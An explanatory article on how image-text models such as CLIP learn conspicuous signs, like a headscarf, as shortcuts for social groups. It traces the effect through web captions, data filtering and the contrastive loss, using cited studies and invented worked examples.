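# Proxy features and shortcuts as a source of social bias in image-text models

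## What does it mean for a model to use a visible sign as a shortcut for a social group?

Image-text models learn from captioned pictures which words go with which images. People use them to search and sort photographs, answer questions about a picture and make new pictures from a written request. The models also show social bias, linking some groups of people to particular jobs, character traits or crimes more readily than other groups. One proposed explanation is that they learn to treat conspicuous signs as stand-ins for social groups, such as a garment for a religion, a hairstyle for an ethnicity or a run-down street for a class.

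A model that uses a headscarf as a shortcut for "Muslim" will give that label to a photograph of any woman wearing one. She may be Muslim, but she may also be a Catholic nun, a farmer keeping the sun off or a fashion model in a designer's scarf. The model will also fail to label a Muslim woman whose hair is uncovered.

Surveys give a rough idea of how common both errors would be. Pew Research Center's *In India, head coverings are worn by most women* reports that 89% of Muslim women in India cover their heads outside the home, as do 86% of Sikh women and 59% of Hindu women. About 81% of Indian adults are Hindu and 13% are Muslim, so the rule "covered head, therefore Muslim" would be wrong about roughly four in five covered women. A rule that could distinguish kinds of covering would do better. In the United States, the rule would miss many Muslim women. Pew Research Center's *Religious beliefs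 and practices* reports that in a 2017 survey, 38% of Muslim women there said they always wear the hijab, or Muslim headscarf, in public, and 42% said they never do.

How well a head covering indicates that a woman is Muslim depends on the region. In the south of India, 83% of Muslim women and 22% of Hindu women cover their heads, so a covering is real evidence of religion. In the north, the figures are 85% and 82%, so it is almost no evidence. A model that learned from southern photographs to associate head coverings with Muslim women would mislabel many Hindu women in northern ones.

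### Three kinds of model and where they learn

A contrastive model takes in an image and a piece of text and puts out a score for how well the two match. The best-known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built at the company OpenAI. A generative vision-language model takes in an image together with a question or instruction and writes an answer. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on the subject, divides such a system into a visual encoder that turns the picture into lists of numbers, a language model that produces the text, and a mechanism that lets the language model draw on those numbers. A text-to-image model runs the other way, from a written prompt to a new picture. ("Vision-language model" serves here as the general name for contrastive and generative models.)

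The headscarf could serve as a shortcut in all three kinds of model. A contrastive model might score the caption "a Muslim woman" highest for the nun, a generative model might write that the nun is Muslim, and a text-to-image model asked for a Muslim woman might draw a headscarf every time. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* that the generative model LLaVA reuses CLIP's image encoder and that the image generator Stable Diffusion relies on CLIP's numerical representations. An association that CLIP learned can therefore affect systems that seem quite different from it.

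The training material comes mostly from the web. Many web images carry alt text, a written description in the page's code that screen readers can speak aloud, and a crawler can collect image and description together at almost no cost. CC3M, an early collection of this kind, took 3.3 million pairs from about 5 billion web pages, according to *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026). For CLIP, Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million pairs from public sources. They looked for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms, a list that started with every word occurring at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term so that common subjects would not dominate. LAION-5B, an open collection, has 5.85 billion pairs.

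Raw image-text pairs are messy, so the people who compile these collections filter them. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), they usually drop very short texts and tiny or corrupted images, keep the languages they want, remove duplicates and try to screen out malicious content. These steps remove a lot of bad data, but they don't check whether a caption is right about the person in the picture or what it leaves out about that person.

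### How a contrastive model puts a label on a picture

A user who wants to sort photographs with CLIP supplies the categories in words, because the model has no built-in list. In the method Radford and colleagues describe, the user puts each category name into a stock sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." A text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in space, and an image encoder turns the photograph into a vector with the same number of entries. The model then compares the direction of the photograph's arrow with that of each sentence's arrow using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two arrows point in exactly the same direction. The photograph gets the label from the sentence with the highest similarity.

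To get probabilities, the model multiplies each similarity by a constant, takes the exponential and divides by the sum of the exponentials for all the labels. Radford and colleagues capped the constant at 100, and at that value small differences in similarity become large differences in probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph has similarity 0.27 to "a photo of a Muslim woman", 0.25 to "a photo of a Christian woman" and 0.24 to "a photo of a Hindu woman". The probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the model appears confident even though the top two similarities differ by only 0.02.

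Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples of the task. It works well for objects. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand object categories, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

The same procedure causes some problems when it is applied to people. The probabilities for the user's labels must add up to 100%, so the model divides them among those labels even if none fits the nun. Adding the label "a woman whose religion is unknown" does not really help, because the model treats it as one more caption to match against the picture. The output does not show whether the face, the cloth or the street behind her raised the score. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) observes that zero-shot use also skips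 the task-specific training in which a developer might correct the model, so any biases it picked up from the web reach the user directly.

### What makes a rule a shortcut

Social categories such as religion, ethnicity, gender and class are groupings of people whose boundaries and meaning depend on social practice. A signifier is a visible feature, such as a headscarf or worn-out shoes, that people in some culture read as a sign of a social category or of status. Settings can also be signifiers. Models can also infer the setting from the person. When Niccoli, Dani and colleagues inserted people of different apparent race into the same scene in *GeoBiaset* (2026), models changed their guess about where the scene was.

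A proxy feature is anything, visible or not, that stands in for another property because the two are correlated. Amazon once developed a hiring tool that learned a preference for men from past human decisions. Removing applicants' names from their résumés would not have fixed this, because the tool could infer gender from the names of all-women colleges. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and groups many such failures under the name "shortcut learning". Researchers had already described the phenomenon under names such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect".

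Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Their stock example is a network that identifies cows by detecting grass. It can score well because most photographs of cows show grass, and nobody notices the shortcut until someone tests the network on a cow on a beach. A network may also make the opposite error and caption an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

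Shortcuts are harder to catch than the cow example may suggest. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also work on new pictures made in the same way, so accuracy on those pictures doesn't reveal which one the network uses. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had used position. Similarly, a high score on ordinary photographs is little evidence that a model isn't using the headscarf as a shortcut. Unusual pictures, such as those of the nun and the bareheaded Muslim, are more informative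 because the headscarf rule gives the wrong answer on them.

Yu, Chu and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to culture in *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*. They describe "symbolic shortcuts", in which a model maps a visible element directly to its most common meaning and neglects the context. They showed nine generative models 77 pictures involving fire, and one model mistook a wildfire for Guy Fawkes Night, the British bonfire festival. They acknowledge that the prompt biased the test towards cultural answers by asking which "cultural event or tradition" the picture showed. Even so, every model recognised at least seven in ten of the emergencies, and several recognised all of them. The models did much worse on festivals that are less prominent online. No model identified more than about one in seven of the pictures of Sadeh, an Iranian fire festival.

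Sarridis and colleagues call an attribute spurious when it correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no causal relation to it. The grass behind a cow fits this definition. A headscarf fits it less well, because faith leads many women to cover their hair. The cow also has a shape that the network should have used instead, but it is harder to say whether a religion or a class has any such feature.

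### Three links that are easy to confuse

A stereotype goes further than a wrong label. It is a generalised belief that links a social category to traits, roles or appearances. People discussing bias in these models often conflate three associations that can exist separately. One links a sign to a category (headscarf to Muslim), and another links a category to a trait (Muslim to violent). There may also be a direct link from sign to trait (headscarf to violent) that doesn't depend on religion.

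In the case of the mislabelled nun, the model linked a sign to the wrong category. A model can also represent two categories similarly, perhaps because they share signs. *MultiModal Bias* (2023) maps how CLIP represents pictures collected for various religions and nationalities. Different religions form well-separated clusters, but the pictures for Islam overlap with those for Arab nationality, even though most Muslims are not Arabs. Some of that overlap may come from the compilers' choice of pictures.

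Hamidieh and colleagues offer what looks like direct evidence for the link from category to trait. They had CLIP models search FairFace, a collection of face photographs labeled with the race and gender that observers perceived, for the faces that best matched each of 374 words. For "terrorist", CLIP returned mostly Middle Eastern men. Hamidieh and colleagues reason that the association must come from the model itself because the pictures contain only a face.

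A picture of a face can still contain visible signs of a social group. In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2025) showed five generative models faces from the same collection and asked for an occupation and a reason. The reasons often mentioned a turban, a bindi or a hijab. So when CLIP returns pictures of Middle Eastern men for "terrorist", it may have relied on perceived ethnicity, or on headgear or a beard, and we can't tell which from the retrieval result.

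Separating the two requires pictures in which only the sign changes. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) generated 500 artificial faces, edited one visible attribute at a time and had six models choose between descriptions such as "competent" and "incompetent" or "wealthy" and "poor". Perceived gender and ethnicity stay the same, so a shift in the answers should come from the edit. Clothing is a partial exception, because it required a switch from head-and-shoulders to full-body pictures. Clothing style changed the answers most, but the large shifts were in judgments of wealth and stylishness, while judgments of personality stayed comparatively stable. Since wealth is a matter of class, much of this result reflects the link from sign to category.

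A model's stated reasons are weaker evidence. In the study by Desai and colleagues, one model cited a turban as its reason for choosing "Criminal" from a list of 32 occupations, while another cited a turban for choosing "Homemaker". One model gave "smiling" as its reason both for calling a man an engineer and for calling a woman a homemaker, and the smile can hardly have decided both.

The links can also form a chain. *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021) describes an experiment in which a captioning model captioned photographs and GPT-3, a text-only language model, continued the captions as stories without receiving the photographs. When the caption for a photograph of a Muslim woman included "headscarf", the story tended to turn violent. In a separate test, GPT-3 completed an analogy about Muslims with "terrorism" 23% of the time, so it may have linked "headscarf"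 to "Muslim" and "Muslim" to violence, or it may have linked "headscarf" to violence directly.

A developer trying to remove this bias could train a model to refuse every question about religion, but the model might still describe a woman less favourably when she wears a headscarf.

### The argument as four claims

With these distinctions in place, the argument that shortcuts strengthen stereotypes comes to four claims:

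1. Web images and their captions tie certain signifiers to certain social categories.
2. Training favours the signifier over weaker or subtler evidence about the person.
3. The trained model then attaches traits or roles to whoever shows the signifier.
4. The result can be more stereotyped than the training data, or than the world.

A sign may be linked to a group in the training data, a model may rely on that sign to identify the group, and the model may associate the sign with other things. Each of these claims could be true without the next. Captions might link headscarves to Islam while a model still weighed the headscarf against a rosary and a convent wall. A model might rely entirely on the headscarf but associate it with nothing beyond the word "Muslim". The three claims also need different evidence. Counting words and pictures in the training data can help show whether the sign and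 group are linked, and pictures that break the usual pattern can help show whether the model relies on the sign. Testing for other associations requires pictures that differ only in the sign.

The fourth claim compares the model with two baselines, its training captions and the world. A model could reproduce its captions exactly and still exaggerate associations in the world, if the captions already do. Hamidieh and colleagues define bias as a disproportionate association between a word and one group compared with others. For the examples they traced, they found the same stereotypes in a large dataset that developers use to train CLIP models. This supports the first claim but leaves the fourth open, because a model that merely copied its data would have given the same result.

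## How do web images and their captions tie certain signs to certain groups?

An image-text model learns from pictures and text, without direct access to anyone's religion or class. It can therefore learn to treat a headscarf as a sign of Islam only if headscarves and the word "Muslim" appear together more often than they would by chance. Part of that correlation exists because many Muslim women cover their hair. People add to it when they choose whom and where to photograph, what to write in the caption, and which image-caption pairs to keep for training.

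### Who is in the pictures, and what surrounds them

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) made the most complete count in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They looked for every person in LAION-400M, a smaller forerunner of LAION-5B, by running a person detector over the 376 million pictures they could download. They discarded people who appeared too small to judge, which left about 200 million boxes, each drawn around one person, in 108 million pictures. One classifier then gave each box a perceived gender, and another gave it one of seven perceived races or ethnicities, or the label "unclear".

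Men account for 42% of the boxes and women for 35%. White people account for about 28%, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes are labeled "unclear" for race. The same tools gave similar proportions on CC12M, another web collection, so the pattern is probably not specific to LAION.

Country names in the alt text show a different imbalance. The United States and India each appear in the alt text of about 600,000 pictures with people in them, although India has around four times the population. China is named most often overall, but fewer than a quarter of the pictures that mention it show anybody. A model could learn a good deal about China from the rest, but not much about its people.

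Some groups appear in different surroundings from others, as well as in smaller numbers. Small numbers alone don't produce a shortcut, because a rare group could still appear in all sorts of surroundings. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, had crowd workers judge the gender and skin tone of 28,315 people in COCO, a standard research collection of everyday scenes. In the images themselves, apart from any captions, lighter-skinned people appeared more with furniture and other indoor objects, and darker-skinned people more with vehicles and outdoor objects.

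Girrbach and colleagues looked for such surroundings on a much larger scale. They had a generative model describe each person, turned the descriptions into vectors, and used sparse autoencoders (networks that break vectors down into recurring patterns) to connect the descriptions with a list of about 2,400 topics. For each group and topic they then estimated the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

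PMI(group, topic) = log [ P(group, topic) / (P(group) × P(topic)) ]

The fraction compares how often a topic and a group occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Unrelated pairs score zero, and a positive score means the topic occurs with that group more often than expected by chance.

The highest-scoring topics for Middle Eastern men included Islam, firearms and the military. For Black men they included basketball, football and assault, and for Black women, gymnastics, skin conditions and poverty. For Southeast Asian women they included markets, fruit and vegetables, and for White women, beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers. A few matches are plainly noise, such as "Java (programming language)", which scored highly for Southeast Asians because it shares its name with the island.

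Girrbach and colleagues take the generic topics for White people as a sign that the collection treats them as the default. The PMI scores seem consistent with this, since the top topic for White men reached only 0.62, against 2.30 for Islam among Middle Eastern women. But some of this gap comes from how PMI is calculated. A group that already makes up a large part of the collection can't be many times over-represented in any topic, so its PMI can't be very high.

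### Labels that may depend on the signs

A more serious problem with these figures comes from how the classifiers learned their labels. To train the race classifier, Girrbach and colleagues collected pictures whose alt text contained a country name or a group term, such as "Kenya" or "Latina". They took a million boxes for each of the seven categories and gave them to three generative models. A box qualified as a training example only if all three models assigned it to the category that the keyword suggested. A third of the boxes in the Black category met this condition, but only 2.7% of those in the Latino category did.

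So the classifier learned what a Latino person looks like from the one in 37 candidates who had a matching caption and whom three models labelled Latino. Anything that made those people recognisable, such as a face, a hat or a market stall, could have become part of its rule. The test pictures were selected the same way, which may be why the classifier did so well on the Latino category. For gender, Girrbach and colleagues found that their classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was out of sight. When they checked 648 pictures by hand, the race labels matched those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators matched each other. But the annotators could see the clothes too, so this agreement doesn't rule out that the labels depend partly on clothing.

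This makes some of the results circular. If the classifier labels a woman Middle Eastern because she wears a headscarf, a link between Middle Eastern women and the topic "Islam" is to be expected. The descriptions add to the problem, since one published example refers to "traditional Middle Eastern attire". People without recognisable cues tend to be labelled "unclear" and left out of the comparison, so the figures for each group mainly describe members who have those cues.

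This is less of a problem for the argument about shortcuts than it would be for a census. A model's training images also show garments and settings, not just faces, so statistics about people whom a classifier labels Middle Eastern may be close to what the model could learn. But the audit can't separate associations with the people from associations with the signs. If the classifier relied on chequered headscarves to assign the label, a link between "Middle Eastern men" and firearms is partly a link between chequered headscarves and firearms.

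### What caption writers leave out

Most bananas are yellow, but "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana". Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, use this example to explain reporting bias, the tendency to leave out what the reader would assume anyway. They trace it to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include giving as much information as is needed and no more. Collecting more captions doesn't fix the problem, because the people who write them have the same habit.

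Kamath and colleagues studied words for space, time, number and negation, not social groups. They estimate that only about 0.1% of captions in LAION's English collection of two billion image-caption pairs use a negation that describes the picture. Captions such as "a woman in a headscarf who is not Muslim" are therefore likely to be very rare, although they would most directly correct the headscarf rule.

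Applied to people, the habit produces what linguists call markedness. A marked form, such as "lioness", carries an extra sign that its unmarked counterpart, "lion", lacks, and people treat the unmarked form as the default. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested whether CLIP had learned this pattern by checking whether it ranked "a photo of a person" above captions that named a race or ethnicity. The plain caption ranked first 47.9% of the time for White faces. For every other group the figure was below 17%, and for East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces it was below 1.5%. In a similar test for gender, the plain caption ranked first 26.7% of the time for men and 15.2% for women.

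This result comes from testing a model, so it supports a claim about captions only indirectly. The use of "white" as a colour word does not seem to explain why it matched faces badly, because "black" should then have matched badly too. "White" usually describes a colour and occurs in about 3% of LAION captions, according to Kamath and colleagues, and "black" is about as common. Yet CLIP chose the plain caption for fewer than 6% of Black faces.

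Zhao and colleagues estimate that the paid workers who wrote COCO's captions used a racial term for 0.03% of the people who appeared White and 0.54% of those who appeared Black, an eighteenfold difference. About a quarter of the captions that called someone White also mentioned a person of another race. Even for Black people, the usual caption has no racial term. A model therefore learns these terms from the few pictures whose captions include them, and those pictures may not be typical. Alt text on the open web may follow different patterns, since website owners often write it for search engines.

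An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a collection of 10,000 image-caption pairs includes 600 pictures of Muslims, each showing one person. Of these people, 200 wear headscarves, as do 100 non-Muslims elsewhere in the collection. A caption writer who sees a headscarf has a clue to the person's religion and a reason to mention it. So the word "Muslim" appears in the captions for 150 of the 200 Muslims with headscarves, but for only 50 of the 400 without.

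| Person in the picture (invented numbers) | Pictures | Captions with "Muslim" |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim, with headscarf | 200 | 150 |
| Muslim, without headscarf | 400 | 50 |
| Not Muslim, with headscarf | 100 | 0 |
| Not Muslim, without headscarf | 9,300 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 |

In these pictures, 33% of the Muslims wear a headscarf (200 of 600). Among the people whose captions contain the word "Muslim", 75% wear one (150 of 200). None of the captions are false. The whole increase comes from the 350 uncovered Muslims whose captions leave out their religion, so the training text doesn't identify them as Muslim.

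PMI shows the same pattern. If headscarves and Muslims were unrelated, about 18 of the pictures would show a Muslim in a headscarf. The actual number is 200, or 11 times as many. Headscarves and the word "Muslim" would occur together in 6 pairs by chance, but they do so in 150, or 25 times as many. PMI is the natural logarithm of this ratio, so it rises from 2.4 for Muslims in the pictures to 3.2 for the word in the captions.

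The result depends on assuming that writers mention religion six times as often when they see a headscarf. If they mentioned it equally often for both groups, the captioned share would stay at 33%. The sixfold ratio is a guess, but it is smaller than the one Zhao and colleagues found for race. The effect is probably weaker for gender. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (2024) notes that captions mention gender more often than other social attributes, and selective mention can distort the share less when most captions mention the attribute.

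### Crime words and unpleasant captions

Alt text can also link a group with a trait like criminality. Girrbach and colleagues searched the LAION-400M captions for 63 crime words, such as "thug", "terrorist" and "fraud", and compared each group's share of the matching pictures with its share of the whole collection. Among the matching pictures, the share of Middle Eastern people was 206% higher, or about triple. The share of men was 57% higher and that of Black people 51% higher. The Southeast Asian, Latino and South Asian shares were between 13% and 20% higher, while the White and East Asian shares were each 22% lower.

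These are relative changes, and White people start from such a large share that they are probably still the biggest group in the crime pictures. A crime word in a caption also doesn't mean that the person shown is a criminal. The list includes "arrest", "suspect" and "prosecution", which fit a police officer or a lawyer just as well, and "battery", which in alt text may well mean an electrical battery. But a contrastive model can't reliably tell these uses apart, because the caption is paired with the whole picture, so a victim's face is also paired with "homicide".

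Caption sentiment follows a similar pattern. Girrbach and colleagues scored the alt text with VADER, a program that rates text using a list of positive and negative words, and set aside the neutral captions. Of the remaining captions of Middle Eastern people, 40% were negative, the highest share for any racial or ethnic group. The figures were 33% for men and 21% for women. However, a separate hate-speech detector scored captions of women higher than those of men, and much of what it picked up was sexual material.

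The association between Middle Eastern people and crime words seems to come partly from the pictures people post, and human captions may add to it. Girrbach and colleagues point out that pictures of Middle Eastern people often show armed conflict, and an accurate caption for a bombed street will be negative. Their machine-written descriptions allow a rough comparison, because the model that wrote them was given the picture but not the alt text. Judging by the changes in share, crime words were roughly four times as common in alt text for Middle Eastern people as for White people (3.06 divided by 0.78), and about twice as common in the machine-written descriptions. The comparison is shaky because at most 0.3% of the machine-written descriptions in any group contained a crime word, and the model's developers had trained it to avoid offensive language.

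### What the filters keep

Most of the pairs that a crawler collects never reach a model. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined the usual filtering method, in which CLIP scores how well each picture matches its alt text and the developer keeps only the pairs above some threshold. For DataComp, a widely used collection, this kept the top 30%. The method removes many useless pairs, such as pictures whose alt text is just "blank", but it also favours pairs that fit what CLIP has already learned. LAION-400M went through a similar filter, so the figures from Girrbach and colleagues describe filtered web data.

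Hong and colleagues applied the filter to 12.8 million pairs. For common words, they checked whether captions with each word passed more often when they also mentioned a woman or a man. Captions with "queen" or "valentines" passed more often if they mentioned a woman, and captions with "technology" or "career" if they mentioned a man. A filter could therefore strengthen a shortcut by discarding more of the pairs that break the pattern.

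If headscarves work the same way, filtering increases the skew in the invented example. Suppose the filter keeps 60% of the pairs that have both a headscarf and the word "Muslim", because they match well, but only 30% of the pairs that have the word without the headscarf. That leaves 90 pairs with a headscarf and 15 without, so the headscarf share among pairs captioned "Muslim" rises from 75% to 86%.

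The filter also changed who was in the pictures. Among pictures with a single detected face, those that software labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after. With a second labelling method, based on CLIP's own representations of faces, the increase was 26% to 39%, so the increase looks reliable but its size is uncertain. Captions with terms such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" failed the filter more often than captions with other identity terms. By the second method, pictures of Black people passed most often and pictures of Asian people least often, with White people in between, so the filter didn't remove all minorities at higher rates. Hong and colleagues caution that such gaps may arise because some websites have better alt text than others, not because the filter reacts to the group itself.

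Developers of image generators often also filter pictures by how attractive they look. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores a picture's attractiveness and helped select the training data for the first versions of Stable Diffusion. A commonly used strict threshold keeps about 625,000 of 1.2 billion pictures. Captions mentioning women, Hindus or Christians are over-represented among those kept, while captions mentioning men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims are under-represented. Over 15,000 of the remaining captions contain "woman" or "women", and nine contain "transgender".

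Captions with "Asian" or "African" were also kept more often than captions with "Caucasian" or "European". Taylor and colleagues point out that this may reflect markedness rather than a preference for Asian and African faces. People seldom mention that someone in a picture is White, so a count of captions misses most White people.

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) gives a further reason to doubt that these skews reflect a preference for certain bodies. Xu took 210 real photographs of faces, made only the skin lighter or darker in small steps, and scored the results with the same predictor. Scores were near their highest for the unaltered photograph and fell in both directions, with little difference between lighter and darker skin. The skews in the captions may have more to do with where the pictures come from. Just over half of the pictures above the strict threshold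 come from 25 websites, including several where photographers and artists show or sell their work, and portrait photographers may post a lot of pictures of women. A model would still learn from the skewed selection, whatever its cause.

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* that selection by CLIP score also removes a disproportionate amount of culturally specific material, and that the loss remains significant even with 100 billion pairs to choose from. For a shortcut that links headscarves to Muslims, the lost variety matters more than the lost volume, because if most pictures of Hindu farmers and Orthodox grandmothers in headscarves were removed, the data would contain few counterexamples.

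A filter can also reinforce what a model has already learned. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) warns that a model that selects its own training data tends to keep examples that confirm its current understanding, so its method mixes in other data. Filtered datasets are still common. A trained filtering network selected DFN-5B, which produced some of the best-performing models in Sarridis and colleagues' comparison of training sets.

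Developers accept the narrower selection partly because it improves scores on the usual tests. In *No Filter* (2024), a model trained only on English image-text pairs scored 0.6 percentage points higher on ImageNet than one trained on pairs from around the world, but 2.2 points lower on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from homes in many countries.

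## Why does training turn these correlations into shortcuts?

What a contrastive model learns from lopsided captions depends on the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises, and on which visible features the image encoder can extract most easily. Such captions don't have to produce a shortcut, because the model could still use everything else in the picture.

### What the loss rewards

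A contrastive model works through its training pairs in batches. For CLIP, Radford and colleagues used 32,768 pairs at a time. Within a batch, the model computes a score s(x, t) for every image x with every caption t, namely their cosine similarity multiplied by a constant. It then converts each image's scores into probabilities, as in zero-shot classification, and takes the probability of the caption that actually came with the image. The loss for that image is minus the natural logarithm of this probability, so it is zero for a certain and correct match and grows as the probability falls. The model does the same for each caption, with the images as candidates, and averages the results. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, give a formula for a batch of N pairs that amounts to this:

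L = −(1/2N) × Σᵢ { ln[ exp s(xᵢ, tᵢ) / Σₖ exp s(xᵢ, tₖ) ] + ln[ exp s(xᵢ, tᵢ) / Σₖ exp s(xₖ, tᵢ) ] }

After each batch, the training program adjusts both encoders slightly to lower L. A model that guessed at random would give the right caption a probability of 1 in 32,768, for a loss of about 10.4. Anything that an image and its caption share, and that most other pairs in the batch lack, can lower the loss.

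The score that makes the loss as low as possible turns out to be the PMI from the previous section, plus a constant. Take the half of the loss in which the model picks a caption for an image. In a very large batch, each caption t turns up in proportion to how common it is, p(t), so the model gives it the probability

q(t|x) = p(t) × exp s(x, t) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of exp s(x, t′) over all captions t′. This half of the loss is lowest when q(t|x) equals p(t|x), the real frequency of the caption given the image. Setting the two equal and solving for the score gives

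s(x, t) = ln[ p(t|x) / p(t) ] + c(x)

The term c(x) can differ from image to image, because adding the same amount to all of one image's scores leaves its probabilities unchanged. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derives this one-way result. The other half of the loss, in which the model picks an image for a caption, gives ln[p(x|t)/p(x)] plus a term that depends only on the caption. Both fractions equal p(x, t)/(p(x)p(t)), so a single score can minimise both halves only if the added term is the same for every image and caption:

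s(x, t) = ln[ p(x, t) / (p(x) × p(t)) ] + constant

No real model quite reaches this ideal. Uesaka and colleagues give two reasons. Training may not find the best solution, and a product of two vectors of fixed length can't reproduce every possible table of PMI values. CLIP's scores must also lie between −100 and 100, whereas the PMI of a pair that never occurs is minus infinity. Uesaka and colleagues also prove that if the learned score is never more than Δ away from the ideal, the loss of a simple classifier built on it changes by at most 2Δ, so small deviations do limited harm.

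Nearly every training picture is unique, so nobody can count how often it occurs with a given caption. An encoder has to treat similar pictures alike, so a picture's score reflects the captions of all the pictures similar to it. The formula doesn't determine which features make two pictures similar.

Real models' accuracy does seem to follow PMI closely, at least for objects. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, calculated the PMI of word pairs in the captions of LAION-400M and generated 200,000 images that each combined an object from ImageNet with something else. They then asked a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to name the object. Its accuracy rose with the pair's PMI (a correlation of 0.97) and was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of pairs than for the bottom 5%. PMI accounts for how common each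 word is, so rare objects don't explain the gap. When Qu and Xie pasted a small picture of another object onto real photographs, the gap between high-PMI and low-PMI pairs was still 10 points.

A model can even treat an object as present when the image contains only the things that usually appear with it. Kim, Koepke and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, erased a frisbee from a photograph of dogs and filled in the gap. The captions that CLIP ranked highest for the edited picture still mentioned a frisbee.

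### The headscarf in numbers

Suppose the image encoder registers only whether a picture shows a headscarf, and the text encoder only whether a caption contains the word "Muslim". In the invented collection of 10,000 pairs, 300 pictures show a headscarf and 200 captions contain the word. Both occur in 150 pairs, which is 25 times the 6 expected by chance. The word occurs without a headscarf in the other 50 pairs, which is 0.26 times the 194 expected by chance. Apart from a constant, the ideal scores are the logarithms of these ratios.

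| Invented numbers | Caption with "Muslim" | Caption without "Muslim" |
|---|---|---|
| Headscarf | ln 25 ≈ 3.2 (150 pairs) | ln 0.51 ≈ −0.7 (150 pairs) |
| No headscarf | ln 0.26 ≈ −1.4 (50 pairs) | ln 1.02 ≈ 0.02 (9,650 pairs) |

This leads to two errors. The 100 covered women who aren't Muslim, including any nuns, get the same score for "Muslim" as the covered Muslims, 3.2, although none of these women's captions contains the word. The 400 uncovered Muslims also get the same score as the 9,300 uncovered people of other faiths or none, −1.4.

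Training rewards the rule that makes both errors. With these scores, the number in each cell is also the amount by which the loss on such a pair falls compared with random guessing. The loss falls by 3.2 on each of the 150 pairs in the top left, which outweighs the rise on 200 other pairs. Averaged over the whole collection, it falls by about 0.046. An encoder that ignored the headscarf and had no other information would do no better than random guessing. The formula gives the same result whether the headscarf and the word occur together because of faith, the habits of caption writers or a filter.

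But the two errors have different causes. An encoder that could distinguish all four kinds of people in the collection would avoid the first error, because covered non-Muslims would get the lowest score for "Muslim" that the model can produce. Covered Muslims would then score ln 37.5 (about 3.6) and uncovered Muslims ln 6.25 (about 1.8). This remaining gap comes entirely from the captions, which mention religion six times as often for the covered women.

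All this assumes that something visible in the picture distinguishes an uncovered Muslim woman from her neighbours. If nothing does, then −1.4 is the correct score for her, because pictures like hers seldom have "Muslim" in the caption. The mistake is to read a score about captions as a judgment about her religion.

### Why a conspicuous sign can win over better evidence

The headscarf rule achieves about 64% of the reduction in loss that an encoder could achieve by telling all four kinds of people apart. A rule that also distinguished nuns from covered Muslims would reach 77%. Networks often fail to learn such additional distinctions as training continues, even though using them would lower the loss further.

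Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explain this by distinguishing a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). To vary the two separately, they generated artificial data with a "core" feature that indicated the correct one of two classes 90% of the time and a "shortcut" feature that was no more reliable. They mixed both into a list of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by amplifying its share. Networks relied more on the amplified feature when the two were equally reliable and, with enough amplification, even when it was less reliable.

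The same researchers measured a network's bias as its reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best possible classifier. The subtraction matters because even the best classifier makes some use of the weaker feature if it carries information. By this standard, a model can treat a headscarf as some evidence of religion, and it takes a shortcut only when it gives the headscarf more weight than the headscarf's reliability justifies.

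Hermann and colleagues derived how availability and predictivity trade off in a simplified two-layer network. If the network is linear, so that its output is a weighted sum of its inputs, availability makes no difference. If it contains ReLU units, a common component that sets negative values to zero, it is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. The value of μ is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and about 0.52 for one that is right 70% of the time, so the less predictive feature would dominate once its amplification was about 2.4 times that of the other. In their experiments with larger networks, adding layers increased the bias toward the more available feature.

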